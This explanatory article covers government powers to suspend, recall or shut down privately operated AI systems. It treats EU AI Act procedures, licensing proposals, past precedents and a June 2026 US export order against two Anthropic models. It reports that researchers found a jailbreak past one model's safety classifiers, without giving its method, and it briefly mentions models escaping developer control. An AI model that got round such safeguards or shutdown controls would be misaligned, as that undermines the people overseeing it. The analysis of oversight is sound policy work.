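# Government rights to withdraw or shut down privately operated AI systems

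## What a government withdraws when it stops an AI system

A withdrawal right is a public authority's legal power to end or suspend a private company's deployment of an AI system. It applies to the operator, the company that makes the system available to users, whether or not that company also developed the model. Governments have long held similar powers over aircraft, chemical plants and drilling rigs. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order against the AI company Anthropic, which then took two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline worldwide.

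Legislators and the press mostly use the term "kill switch" for this subject. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses it for a system that lets an organisation rapidly shut down a process it believes is contributing to a harmful event, like those in refineries and chemical plants. A kill switch in that sense is equipment, whereas a withdrawal right is authority, and a country can have either without the other. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) looked for both in 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that in roughly 80% of them nothing stopped the system. Among incidents where a stop would have been possible, those involving deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores usually had somebody with some practical means to intervene but nobody with clear authority to do so. In those involving vehicles and robots, the means itself was mostly missing. This split should be treated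 with some caution because two language models did the first coding, and they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases before a fixed procedure settled their differences.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut down and what would justify it. What would be shut down is the easiest of these to determine, because it depends on machinery.

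### Where a request can stop

In a hypothetical hospital, an emergency department nurse types a new patient's symptoms into a triage assistant, a program that suggests who should see a doctor first. The vendor that sells the assistant is a small software company with no model of its own, so it rents one from a model company. The assistant adds instructions to the nurse's note and sends the text over the internet to the model company's interface, the gateway through which other firms' software submits requests. The interface checks the vendor's credentials and passes the text to the model. The model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which servers hold in the memory of specialised chips. Those servers often stand in a data centre that belongs to another company, the host. The answer appears on the nurse's screen a few seconds later.

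This is a hosted model, which means users reach it over a network and the weights stay on machines that the operator or its host controls. The request passes through two operators, the vendor that operates the assistant and the company that operates the model, and somebody can stop it at any of five points.

| Point | Who controls it | What a stop there does | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Hospital or vendor | Locks out one nurse or one hospital | The assistant, for everyone else |
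| Application | Vendor | Ends the triage assistant | The model and every other product built on it |
| Interface | Model company | Cuts off chosen customers or blocks one kind of request | The model, for customers who still have access |
| Weights | Model company | Ends the model for every customer | The stored file, which the company can load again |
| Data centre | Host, or a model company that owns its own | Takes away the machines | Copies running in other data centres |

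The stops further down the table are less targeted. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, covers much of the same range. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to block accounts, restrict access, disable single capabilities, cut a model's computing power, refuse new requests or shut the model down completely. Any government order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company would carry out the order, and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

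How precisely a government can restrict access also depends on which users the operator can tell apart. The June 2026 order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

Opinions differ on how much a government gains by acting at the data centre. A legal briefing on Mondaq calls closing the data centre, or disconnecting users from it, the simplest way to stop today's AI systems. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports the contrary view that there is no single plug to pull, because these services run across many data centres with backup systems for outages. Both can be right, depending on who acts. The model company can refuse requests everywhere by changing its own software, while an outsider cutting power has to reach every site to get the same result. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats the host as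 an intermediary between AI companies and regulators, since developers often rent their computing. Some AI companies run their own data centres, though, which leaves no independent host to receive an order. In Perez's survey of forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks, no instrument in force covered the chips, the electricity supply or the servers a deployment runs on.

Stopping the system at any of these points also does not undo what it has already done, such as sending messages or changing records. In the hospital, the patients the assistant ranked this morning keep waiting in that order until a person re-sorts them.

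Much of this machinery is absent with an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. If the hospital had downloaded one onto its own server, the nurse's request would never leave the building. A government could order the developer to take down the download page. It could also order the hospital to switch off its copy, but only if it knew the hospital had one. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point raises the same difficulty about AI in general, which already runs on phones and laptops: "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

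### Suspension, revocation, recall

A suspension is a temporary stop, and operation may resume once the operator meets set conditions. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every plane needed before flying again. A revocation permanently cancels a licence or permit. A recall takes systems that users already have out of service. A shutdown order is a binding instruction to stop a running system, and a government may use one to carry out a suspension or a recall.

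A recall can leave an AI system running. In December 2023, the US vehicle-safety regulator recalled some two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. The remedy was a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and, as Perez points out, every car stayed on the road.

European law uses two of these words more narrowly. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which sets out the definitions in the EU AI Act, limits "withdrawal" to measures that keep a system still in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. "Recall" applies to systems that deployers, the organisations that use them, already have, and it includes "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows both definitions unchanged. (The Act's "operator" is also wider than the sense used here, and takes in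 importers, distributors and deployers.)

An EU withdrawal of the triage assistant would therefore stop the vendor from signing up new hospitals but leave the assistant working for nurses who already use it, while a recall would shut it off for them too. Recalling physical goods is quite different from withdrawing them, because someone has to collect the units already sold. The vendor of a hosted system can do both remotely. The general term "withdrawal right" covers both.

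A government can only revoke a licence that exists, and companies offer most AI systems without one. California could suspend the driverless-taxi permits of the company Cruise in 2023 because Cruise was required to hold them. Chatbots have no comparable permit to suspend. US Executive Order 14,409, of June 2026, states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing them. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters that AI companies would have to renew every ten years, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not an introduced bill. A government that wants to stop an unlicensed system therefore has to act through product law, export control, an emergency statute, a contract it has signed or money it pays.

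### Three grounds for stopping a system

Governments stop AI systems because the operator broke a rule, there is an emergency, or the public interest has changed through nobody's fault. The reason affects how much process the operator gets beforehand and whether anyone owes it money afterwards.

When a company is accused of a breach, the authority must first establish what the company did, and it commonly gives the company a chance to fix the problem. Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop a violation, but only after an investigation. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services reserve suspension for providers that refuse to correct a problem and for serious cases. A company that loses its business because it broke the conditions for operating it has little claim to compensation.

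In emergencies, governments tend to issue the order first and hear arguments later. The order grounding the 737 MAX took effect immediately, within days of the second crash and before any finding of cause. But sometimes an agency must go to court even when the danger is urgent. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to petition a federal judge. American proposals for AI also differ on whether the government needs a court order. Under the Frontier Act, a House bill described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". A draft bill circulated by Anthropic would set narrower conditions, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).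 It would allow a halt only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the halt.

Whether a government should pay the operator is harder to decide after an emergency than after a breach. The operator may deserve payment because it did nothing wrong, but the danger may still come from its own product, which is a reason not to pay.

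When the public interest changes, a government can stop companies that have followed every rule. The nearest example in Perez's history is the six-month ban on deepwater drilling that the US Department of the Interior imposed after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The example is imperfect because an accident prompted the ban, but the ban also applied to rigs that had not had an accident. A district court blocked it as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", and faulted the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

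The operator's case for payment is strongest here, because the public benefits while one company bears the cost. The extreme form is what US law calls a regulatory taking, a regulation that burdens property so heavily that the government must pay for it. Government contracts often address the problem in advance through termination for convenience, which lets the government end a contract when the other side is not at fault, in return for a defined payment.

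Authorities can stop an AI system under ordinary product law without a breach. The EU AI Act requires them to act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### The same hospital under each ground

Suppose the vendor has sold its triage assistant without the technical documentation the law requires. The regulator gives the vendor a written deadline to supply it and orders a recall if the documentation does not arrive. The vendor bears its own loss from the recall. The order covers only the triage assistant, so the hospital's other software keeps working even if it runs on the same model.

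Now suppose the vendor's paperwork is in order, but researchers show that anyone can get the underlying model to break into computer networks. The government orders the model company to stop the model at once. The triage assistant stops too, although neither the vendor nor the hospital did anything wrong or received the order. Anadolu Agency reports that the AI Kill Switch Act might require the model company to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Without such a rule, the hospital has to rely on its contracts, which usually offer little protection. Anthropic's standard terms, which Mondaq quotes, let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for the consequences.

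In the last version, the model is safe and its paperwork is in order. After a long public debate, Parliament decides that only people should rank patients in emergency departments. It can give a year's notice, which the hospital can use to retrain its staff. But the vendor built a lawful product and has lost the market for it, so it has a far better argument for compensation than in the other two versions.

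A government may stop an AI system because of an emergency, a finding of fault or a change of policy. A nurse who uses the system loses it in each case, but the ground affects which company gets the order, how much warning anyone has and who pays. An emergency order is quicker than a change of policy, and a finding of fault is cheaper, so a government that has changed its mind has a motive to claim an emergency or a fault instead.

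### Affordable, fast enough, credible

A country can afford a withdrawal right if it can bear the full cost of using it. That cost includes any payment to the operator, the losses of people who relied on the system, and the expense of keeping a fallback ready (a backup system, an earlier model or a manual procedure). The hospital's fallback is staff who can still triage patients without the system, and keeping them in practice costs money every year, even if the government never orders a withdrawal.

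A shutdown is fast enough if the system stops before the danger does its damage. The time between the first sign of danger and the damage must cover noticing the problem, deciding, delivering the order, carrying it out and checking the result. The speed needed depends on the danger. The EU AI Act gives operators of non-compliant systems at most fifteen working days to act, which may be long enough to supply missing documentation but too long when a model is attacking a power grid.

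A government's right to shut down an AI system is credible if operators expect the government to use it when its conditions hold. A duty to stop does not guarantee that people will. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project that found they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. An operator that expects officials to behave like those pilots has little reason to prepare for a shutdown or fear one. Even a right that is easy and quick to use could lack credibility, because officials may be more reluctant to switch off a system the more people depend on it.

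## Withdrawal under product, licensing and data protection law

In the European Union, a regulator takes a dangerous AI system off the market much as it would a dangerous toy. It investigates, tells the company to fix the product, and bans the product if the company does not. Laws written without AI in mind can have a similar effect. California stopped Cruise's driverless taxis by suspending the company's permits, and Italy used data protection law to stop a chatbot.

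### The European procedure

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79* gives the first decision to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety. If the authority has reason to think the hospital's triage assistant endangers patients, it must first evaluate whether the assistant complies with the AI Act. The article sets no time limit for this evaluation. If the authority finds a breach, it must order the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall the assistant. The authority sets the deadline, which can be no longer than fifteen working days. The vendor must then fix the problem across the whole EU market.

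If the vendor misses the deadline, the authority can ban or restrict the assistant in its own country, withdraw it or recall it. It then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaches one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries' authorities must restrict the system too. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the authority and the company and evaluates the measure. Springlex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* (2024) sets out this procedure. Because the authority imposes the domestic ban before it notifies anyone, the objection period delays only the ban's spread to other countries.

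In an urgent case, an authority could set a deadline of a day or two. But it must still carry out the evaluation, and under Article 79 it can impose its own ban only after the vendor has failed to act.

National authorities lost part of this work in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (one that can serve many purposes). The AI Office also took over systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. OpenAI's ChatGPT therefore goes to the AI Office. The triage assistant stays with the national authority because its vendor rents the model from another company.

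A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of a breach can ask the AI Office to take the case, and may wait up to four months for an answer. If the AI Office agrees, it investigates, sends the company its preliminary findings and can then order compliance within a "reasonable period". A company that ignores the order risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

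For now, these authorities have few rules to enforce beyond the Act's prohibitions, most of which have applied since February 2025. An Article 79 order requires a breach, and the 2026 regulation postponed the main duties for most high-risk systems, including the duty to keep technical documentation, until 2 December 2027. Systems in regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so no authority can yet recall the hospital's assistant for missing documentation. Even after the deadline, the Act will generally not apply to an assistant that was already on the market, unless the vendor significantly changes its design. A system meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not its design changes.

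### Systems that comply, and the models underneath

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. According to Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024), the authority must carry out the same evaluation and consult the national body that protects fundamental rights. It then requires the company to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk. The authority may set a deadline, but there is no fifteen-day maximum. The company could have to change the software or discontinue the product, depending on what is needed to remove the risk.

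A decision under Article 82 also has less effect in other member states. Perez notes that every member state must restrict a non-compliant system once the Commission upholds a measure against it, but if the system is compliant, the Commission may only propose further measures. A compliant triage assistant that Italy considers too dangerous could therefore stay in use in French hospitals.

These articles apply to AI systems, such as the triage assistant, not to the general-purpose model underneath. Only the Commission can act against the model. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* provides that the Commission "may request" a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's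 *Article 93*.

The Commission can prepare a case by demanding documents from the provider (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 91*). The AI Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models), the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Article 93 sets no deadline for these steps.

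The Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" before it can ask a provider for measures to reduce a systemic risk. Oddly, Article 93 sets no such condition for the much more drastic step of withdrawing or recalling the model, beyond the general requirement that a request be "necessary and appropriate". A provider would presumably argue in court that the stricter test should apply to both. It is also unclear what recalling a model involves, because the Act defines recall only for AI systems. For a hosted model, the natural reading is that the provider stops serving it. The provider of an open-weight model cannot do the same for copies that others have downloaded.

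Providers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models have also undertaken to withdraw or recall a model if they themselves judge its systemic risks to be unacceptable.

There is no sign yet that any authority has used these powers. Perez's account, dated 4 October 2026, cites no case of a system or model being withdrawn or recalled under the AI Act. This is weak evidence about how willing authorities are to act, because the Commission's power over models was then two months old and most high-risk duties were more than a year away.

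### Seven binding stops in forty instruments

Only seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey contain a binding stop. He counted as a binding stop any power to order a halt, duty to carry one out or requirement to build in the ability to halt.

| Instrument | Who acts | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National authority, Commission, or the companies themselves | A breach or a risk | A system's supply or use, or a model's availability |
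| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider, within 96 hours | A licensee removed the system's ability to label AI-made content | That licensee's use |
| China, generative AI rules (2023) | Regulators | The provider refuses to correct a problem, or the case is serious | The service |
| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | The provider, or regulators | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct a breach | The service or some of its functions |
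| Korea, informatization law | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The system and the service |
| Korea, AI law (2026) | The science minister | An investigation finds a breach | The violation, which may mean the service |
| Vietnam, AI law | The developer or provider, or state agencies | A serious incident | The system |

The figure of seven in forty exaggerates the shortage, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that all address the same problem, a distressed user talking to a machine. Counting them as one would make it seven in twenty-eight. Another twelve are treaties, international principles, technical standards and company policies, most of which nobody would expect to contain a binding power to stop anything. The gaps in the seven are more worrying than their small number.

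Korea's older law comes closest to giving the government an emergency shutdown power. An agency head can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no institution exists to run it. Korea's newer AI law mentions the emergency shutdown only once, in a provision to fund research into how to carry one out.

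Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension or recall. Systems already running when the law took effect have a year to comply, or eighteen months in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the state can suspend any of these systems that it judges likely to cause serious harm.

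China's rules mainly aim to control information. Under the 2023 rules, regulators normally issue warnings, public criticism and orders to correct a problem before they suspend a service. The 2026 rules, which cover services that imitate a human companion, require providers to limit or stop a service if they discover a major security threat, without waiting for an order. Providers must also notify users before a service ends, which few of the other laws require.

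None of the seven explains how several companies should coordinate a stop, as they would have to for a service like the triage assistant, which runs on a vendor's software and another company's model. Only China's 2026 rules require a provider to keep records when it stops a service. The EU Act requires that a high-risk system be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", usually through a stop button, but it does not define a safe state, and no public authority may press the button. A hospital that suspects a risk must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the regulator, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

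The laws also rarely set out how a stopped system can return to service. Perez found none that specifies who may approve the return or on what evidence. This omission is serious for the hospital, which needs to know whether to wait a week for its AI assistant or retrain its staff.

### What a permit adds

Perez left out laws, such as vehicle codes, that govern older activities in which companies now use AI. Some of these laws give governments strong powers to stop a system. A Texas statute, for example, directs the state to suspend, cancel or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is not in a safe condition. California used a similar power against Cruise, which General Motors owned.

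On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which struck her and dragged her as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. It found that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department set no end date and said it would restore the permits only once Cruise met its requirements. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board. It never resumed its driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

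Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, European regulators followed on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration on 13 March. Planes already in the air could finish their flights. The fault lay in the design of an automatic flight-control system and in how it interacted with a sensor and the pilots, so replacing a part would not have fixed it. Boeing had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and regulators had to recertify the plane. The US ban ended on 18 November 2020, twenty months after it began.

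The American order had no end date. Lifting it required proof that the danger had been removed, but not a completed crash investigation. This gives the company a strong reason to cooperate, because it earns no revenue until that proof exists. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, by contrast, the authority must find a breach before it can order anything, and the company keeps operating in the meantime.

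This depended on expertise as well as the permit. Aviation regulators could judge Boeing's repairs because they had engineers, test methods and decades of accident records. Perez points out that airlines also employ their own engineers, who can challenge the manufacturer. A hospital, by contrast, cannot inspect the model behind its triage assistant, and regulators are only starting to learn how to evaluate such models. Without that expertise, a regulator could suspend an AI permit quickly but would not know when to restore it.

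### Blocking a chatbot in one country

Regulators have also stopped chatbots without relying on permits or AI laws. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, gave people too little information, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI closed the service to users in Italy. OpenAI reopened it on 28 April after publishing fuller privacy information, giving people a way to object to the use of their data in training, and asking users to confirm their age.

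The order stopped one service in Italy for about four weeks. The model kept running elsewhere, and people in Italy could still reach it through a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. But the Garante did get OpenAI to change its product, both in Italy and elsewhere.

The same approach worked less well against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in January 2025. DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app had by then disappeared from Italian app stores, so new users could not download it, but it remained on the phones of people who had already installed it. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models. Italian companies could therefore run copies on their own servers without sending data to DeepSeek, and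 an order against DeepSeek's data processing could not affect those copies.

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. A country can block a service through its own internet providers, without the company's cooperation. Grok continued to run abroad, however, and people in both countries could still reach it through a virtual private network. Both governments restored access within weeks, after receiving assurances about new safeguards.

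The EU has since written a rule for cases like Grok's. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act will prohibit companies from offering systems that foreseeably produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the company has reasonable safeguards. Grok is part of X, which the EU classes as a very large online platform, so the AI Office would handle the case. The rule should give the EU a more lasting remedy than a network block, because the EU can require the company to repair the system, but enforcement will almost certainly take longer.

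Governments can impose these national blocks quickly and with little preparation. The blocks work best against a company that wants to keep its customers in the country, as OpenAI did. They have also caused little disruption, partly because few essential services in Italy, Indonesia or Malaysia depended on these chatbots when the governments acted, though that may change.

### Making deployment depend on a licence

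Some proposals would require AI systems to have a permit like Cruise's. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes a digital certificate that every high-risk deployment would need before operating. Each certificate would cover one system for one use in one place, so the triage assistant would need one for emergency triage under EU law and another for the same job in the United States.

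An assessor would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (how well the system follows human goals and professional rules), effects on third parties, control (how reliably people can override it or shut it down) and auditability. A government would set a minimum for each score, and a deployment that fell below any of them would normally be refused. Where safety is critical, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to meet the minimum, so that a company could not win approval with uncertain evidence. Some deployments would be approved with conditions, such as a human veto. Approved deployments would receive a certificate with an expiry date, which the authority could suspend or revoke after a serious incident, a change in the model's behaviour or a change in the law. Hospitals and insurers could check the certificate's status automatically.

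The scoring rule has a flaw as written. It approves only deployments whose scores are all high enough, but Saparning defines the risk score as the expected likelihood and severity of harm, so a higher score means more danger. Taken literally, the rule would reject the triage assistant because its risk score is too low. The score for effects on third parties has the same problem. Reversing both scales would fix this, but deciding where to set the minimums is harder, because no government has an agreed way to measure whether a model's alignment is a 70 or an 80.

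The certificate would still add something that product law lacks. An authority could stop a system by suspending its permission, without first proving a breach and waiting for the company to miss a deadline. It would also know which systems were operating, and where. Because the certificate would expire, a company that wanted to continue would have to produce fresh evidence, whereas under the AI Act a system generally stays in use until somebody acts against it. The hospital would learn of a suspension directly, even if its vendor was slow to mention it.

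Revoking a certificate makes continued use of the system illegal but does not switch it off. The ban is enough to stop a hospital that fears losing its insurance, but not someone running an open-weight model in secret.

The main objection to licensing is that it keeps new companies out. Much of the cost of testing and documentation is the same whether a product has ten customers or ten million, so it burdens small companies most. Europe's experience partly supports this objection. In its 2026 regulation, the European Union acknowledged that the AI Act's compliance burden was "heavier than expected" and simplified some requirements for smaller companies. It attributed the burden partly to late technical standards and national bodies that were not ready. Because companies did not need a licence to operate, the EU could postpone the duties. If they had needed one, the same delays could have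 kept every new system off the market and shielded those already licensed from new competition.

The burden of licensing depends on which AI systems need a licence. Companies that sell medical devices to hospitals have already adapted to an approval process, and requiring a certificate for AI used in emergency triage would place a similar burden on similar companies. Requiring a licence for every chatbot would be far harder to justify, since most uses are harmless and many of the developers are small.

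Licensing could also weaken the power of withdrawal it is supposed to create. If only a few large companies can afford certificates, more hospitals, banks and public offices will depend on the same few systems. The authority could still revoke a certificate quickly, but doing so would cause more disruption, so officials would have more reason to hesitate.

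## Shutdown under export control: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The government had no AI licence that it could have revoked instead.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. The public got Fable 5, which has classifiers (smaller AI systems) that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous.

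Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of those safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic what it had found. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday, 11 June. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

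Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Washington time that gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The call came hours before the export order was issued, and Anthropic let the deadline pass. Several later accounts wrongly describe the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the order.

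Anthropic received the binding order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. It had cut off users' access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later.

Bloomberg News (2026), which saw a copy, reports that the letter required a licence before Anthropic gave foreign nationals access anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but not its older models. Lutnick apparently wanted a complete shutdown. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected on a call that evening that the order meant the company could not have the model out at all, Lutnick answered, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

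### The reason and the reply

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. The main reason officials gave elsewhere was Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

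Albergotti (2026) reports a further motive in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company, and a source told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. If officials had that incident in mind, it was a poor reason to take Fable 5 away from the public.

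Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. According to Anthropic, other companies' public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases.

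Amazon's report contained one case in which Fable 5 had produced code to exploit a flaw. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made similar objections in an open letter.

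These tests are good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that Fable 5 was safe. Only its safeguards separate it from Mythos 5, so a failure that would be trivial in a weaker model could matter a great deal in Fable 5, and Anthropic expects somebody to find a far broader jailbreak eventually. But officials could have raised this concern before the release. Anthropic had told them about the launch several times, a source close to the company told Axios, and they had not objected. The government has not disclosed a specific threat, so outsiders can check only Anthropic's side of the technical dispute.

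### How an export rule reaches a hosted model

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. It normally imposes a new control by publishing a rule, often after a period for public comment. It can bypass this process by sending a company a private "is informed" letter stating that the company now needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement applies immediately.

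BIS had previously used such letters to block exports of advanced chips to China, and the law firm HSF Kramer names NVIDIA as a recipient. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need formal approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review applications for export licences. BIS did not seek an interagency review of the letter to Anthropic.

Perez describes the June directive as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated, but law firms give more detail. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" letter from BIS, and Mayer Brown (2026) names the two legal provisions it relied on. The accounts probably differ because of who published the text. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. That version cites both provisions but does not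 explain how they apply.

Sending model weights to a server in Paris is an export. The "deemed export" rule also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in California who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident is a foreign person under this rule, and Anthropic employed many such engineers.

Suppose the hospital with the triage assistant is in Chicago, the assistant runs on Fable 5, and the nurse is in the United States on a temporary visa. Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic would need a licence before the model could answer her. But Anthropic receives only the vendor's credentials and the text of the request. It does not know the nurse's name or nationality, and the vendor has never had a reason to ask. Anthropic knew just as little about a vast number of other Fable 5 users, and it risked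 prosecution if it served any of them without a required licence. It could not verify everyone's nationality in one evening, so the only safe course was to stop serving the model to all users.

A future order of this kind might have a smaller effect, because an export control shuts a model down completely only as long as the operator cannot tell which users are foreign. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect information about citizenship. An operator with that information can block foreigners and keep serving Americans. The American public would not lose the model, but it would also stay available to American criminals, whose attacks are no less dangerous.

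### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that an export control on an AI model might cover.

| What the control covers | Who loses access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who work with the file | Customers never receive the weights, so almost all of them could carry on |
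| Dangerous outputs, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who ask for them | A ban on all use is justified only if the model's filters do not work |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Export rules have not traditionally covered remote use of American software |

The letter imposed the broadest of these controls, which has the weakest legal support. A user receives answers from the model but never sees its weights, design or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and said in 2016 that technology is not released merely because someone could access it.

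The government could answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay argues that such laborious copying should not count as a release, by analogy with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

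A control on outputs has a stronger rationale. As Just Security points out, a foreign adversary can benefit from a model without having its weights, because it may be able to get controlled technical information by asking. If Fable 5 wrote the software for a missile's guidance system, its answer could be an export. But Lutnick's letter did not single out any kind of answer, so it also covered the nurse's question about a patient with chest pain.

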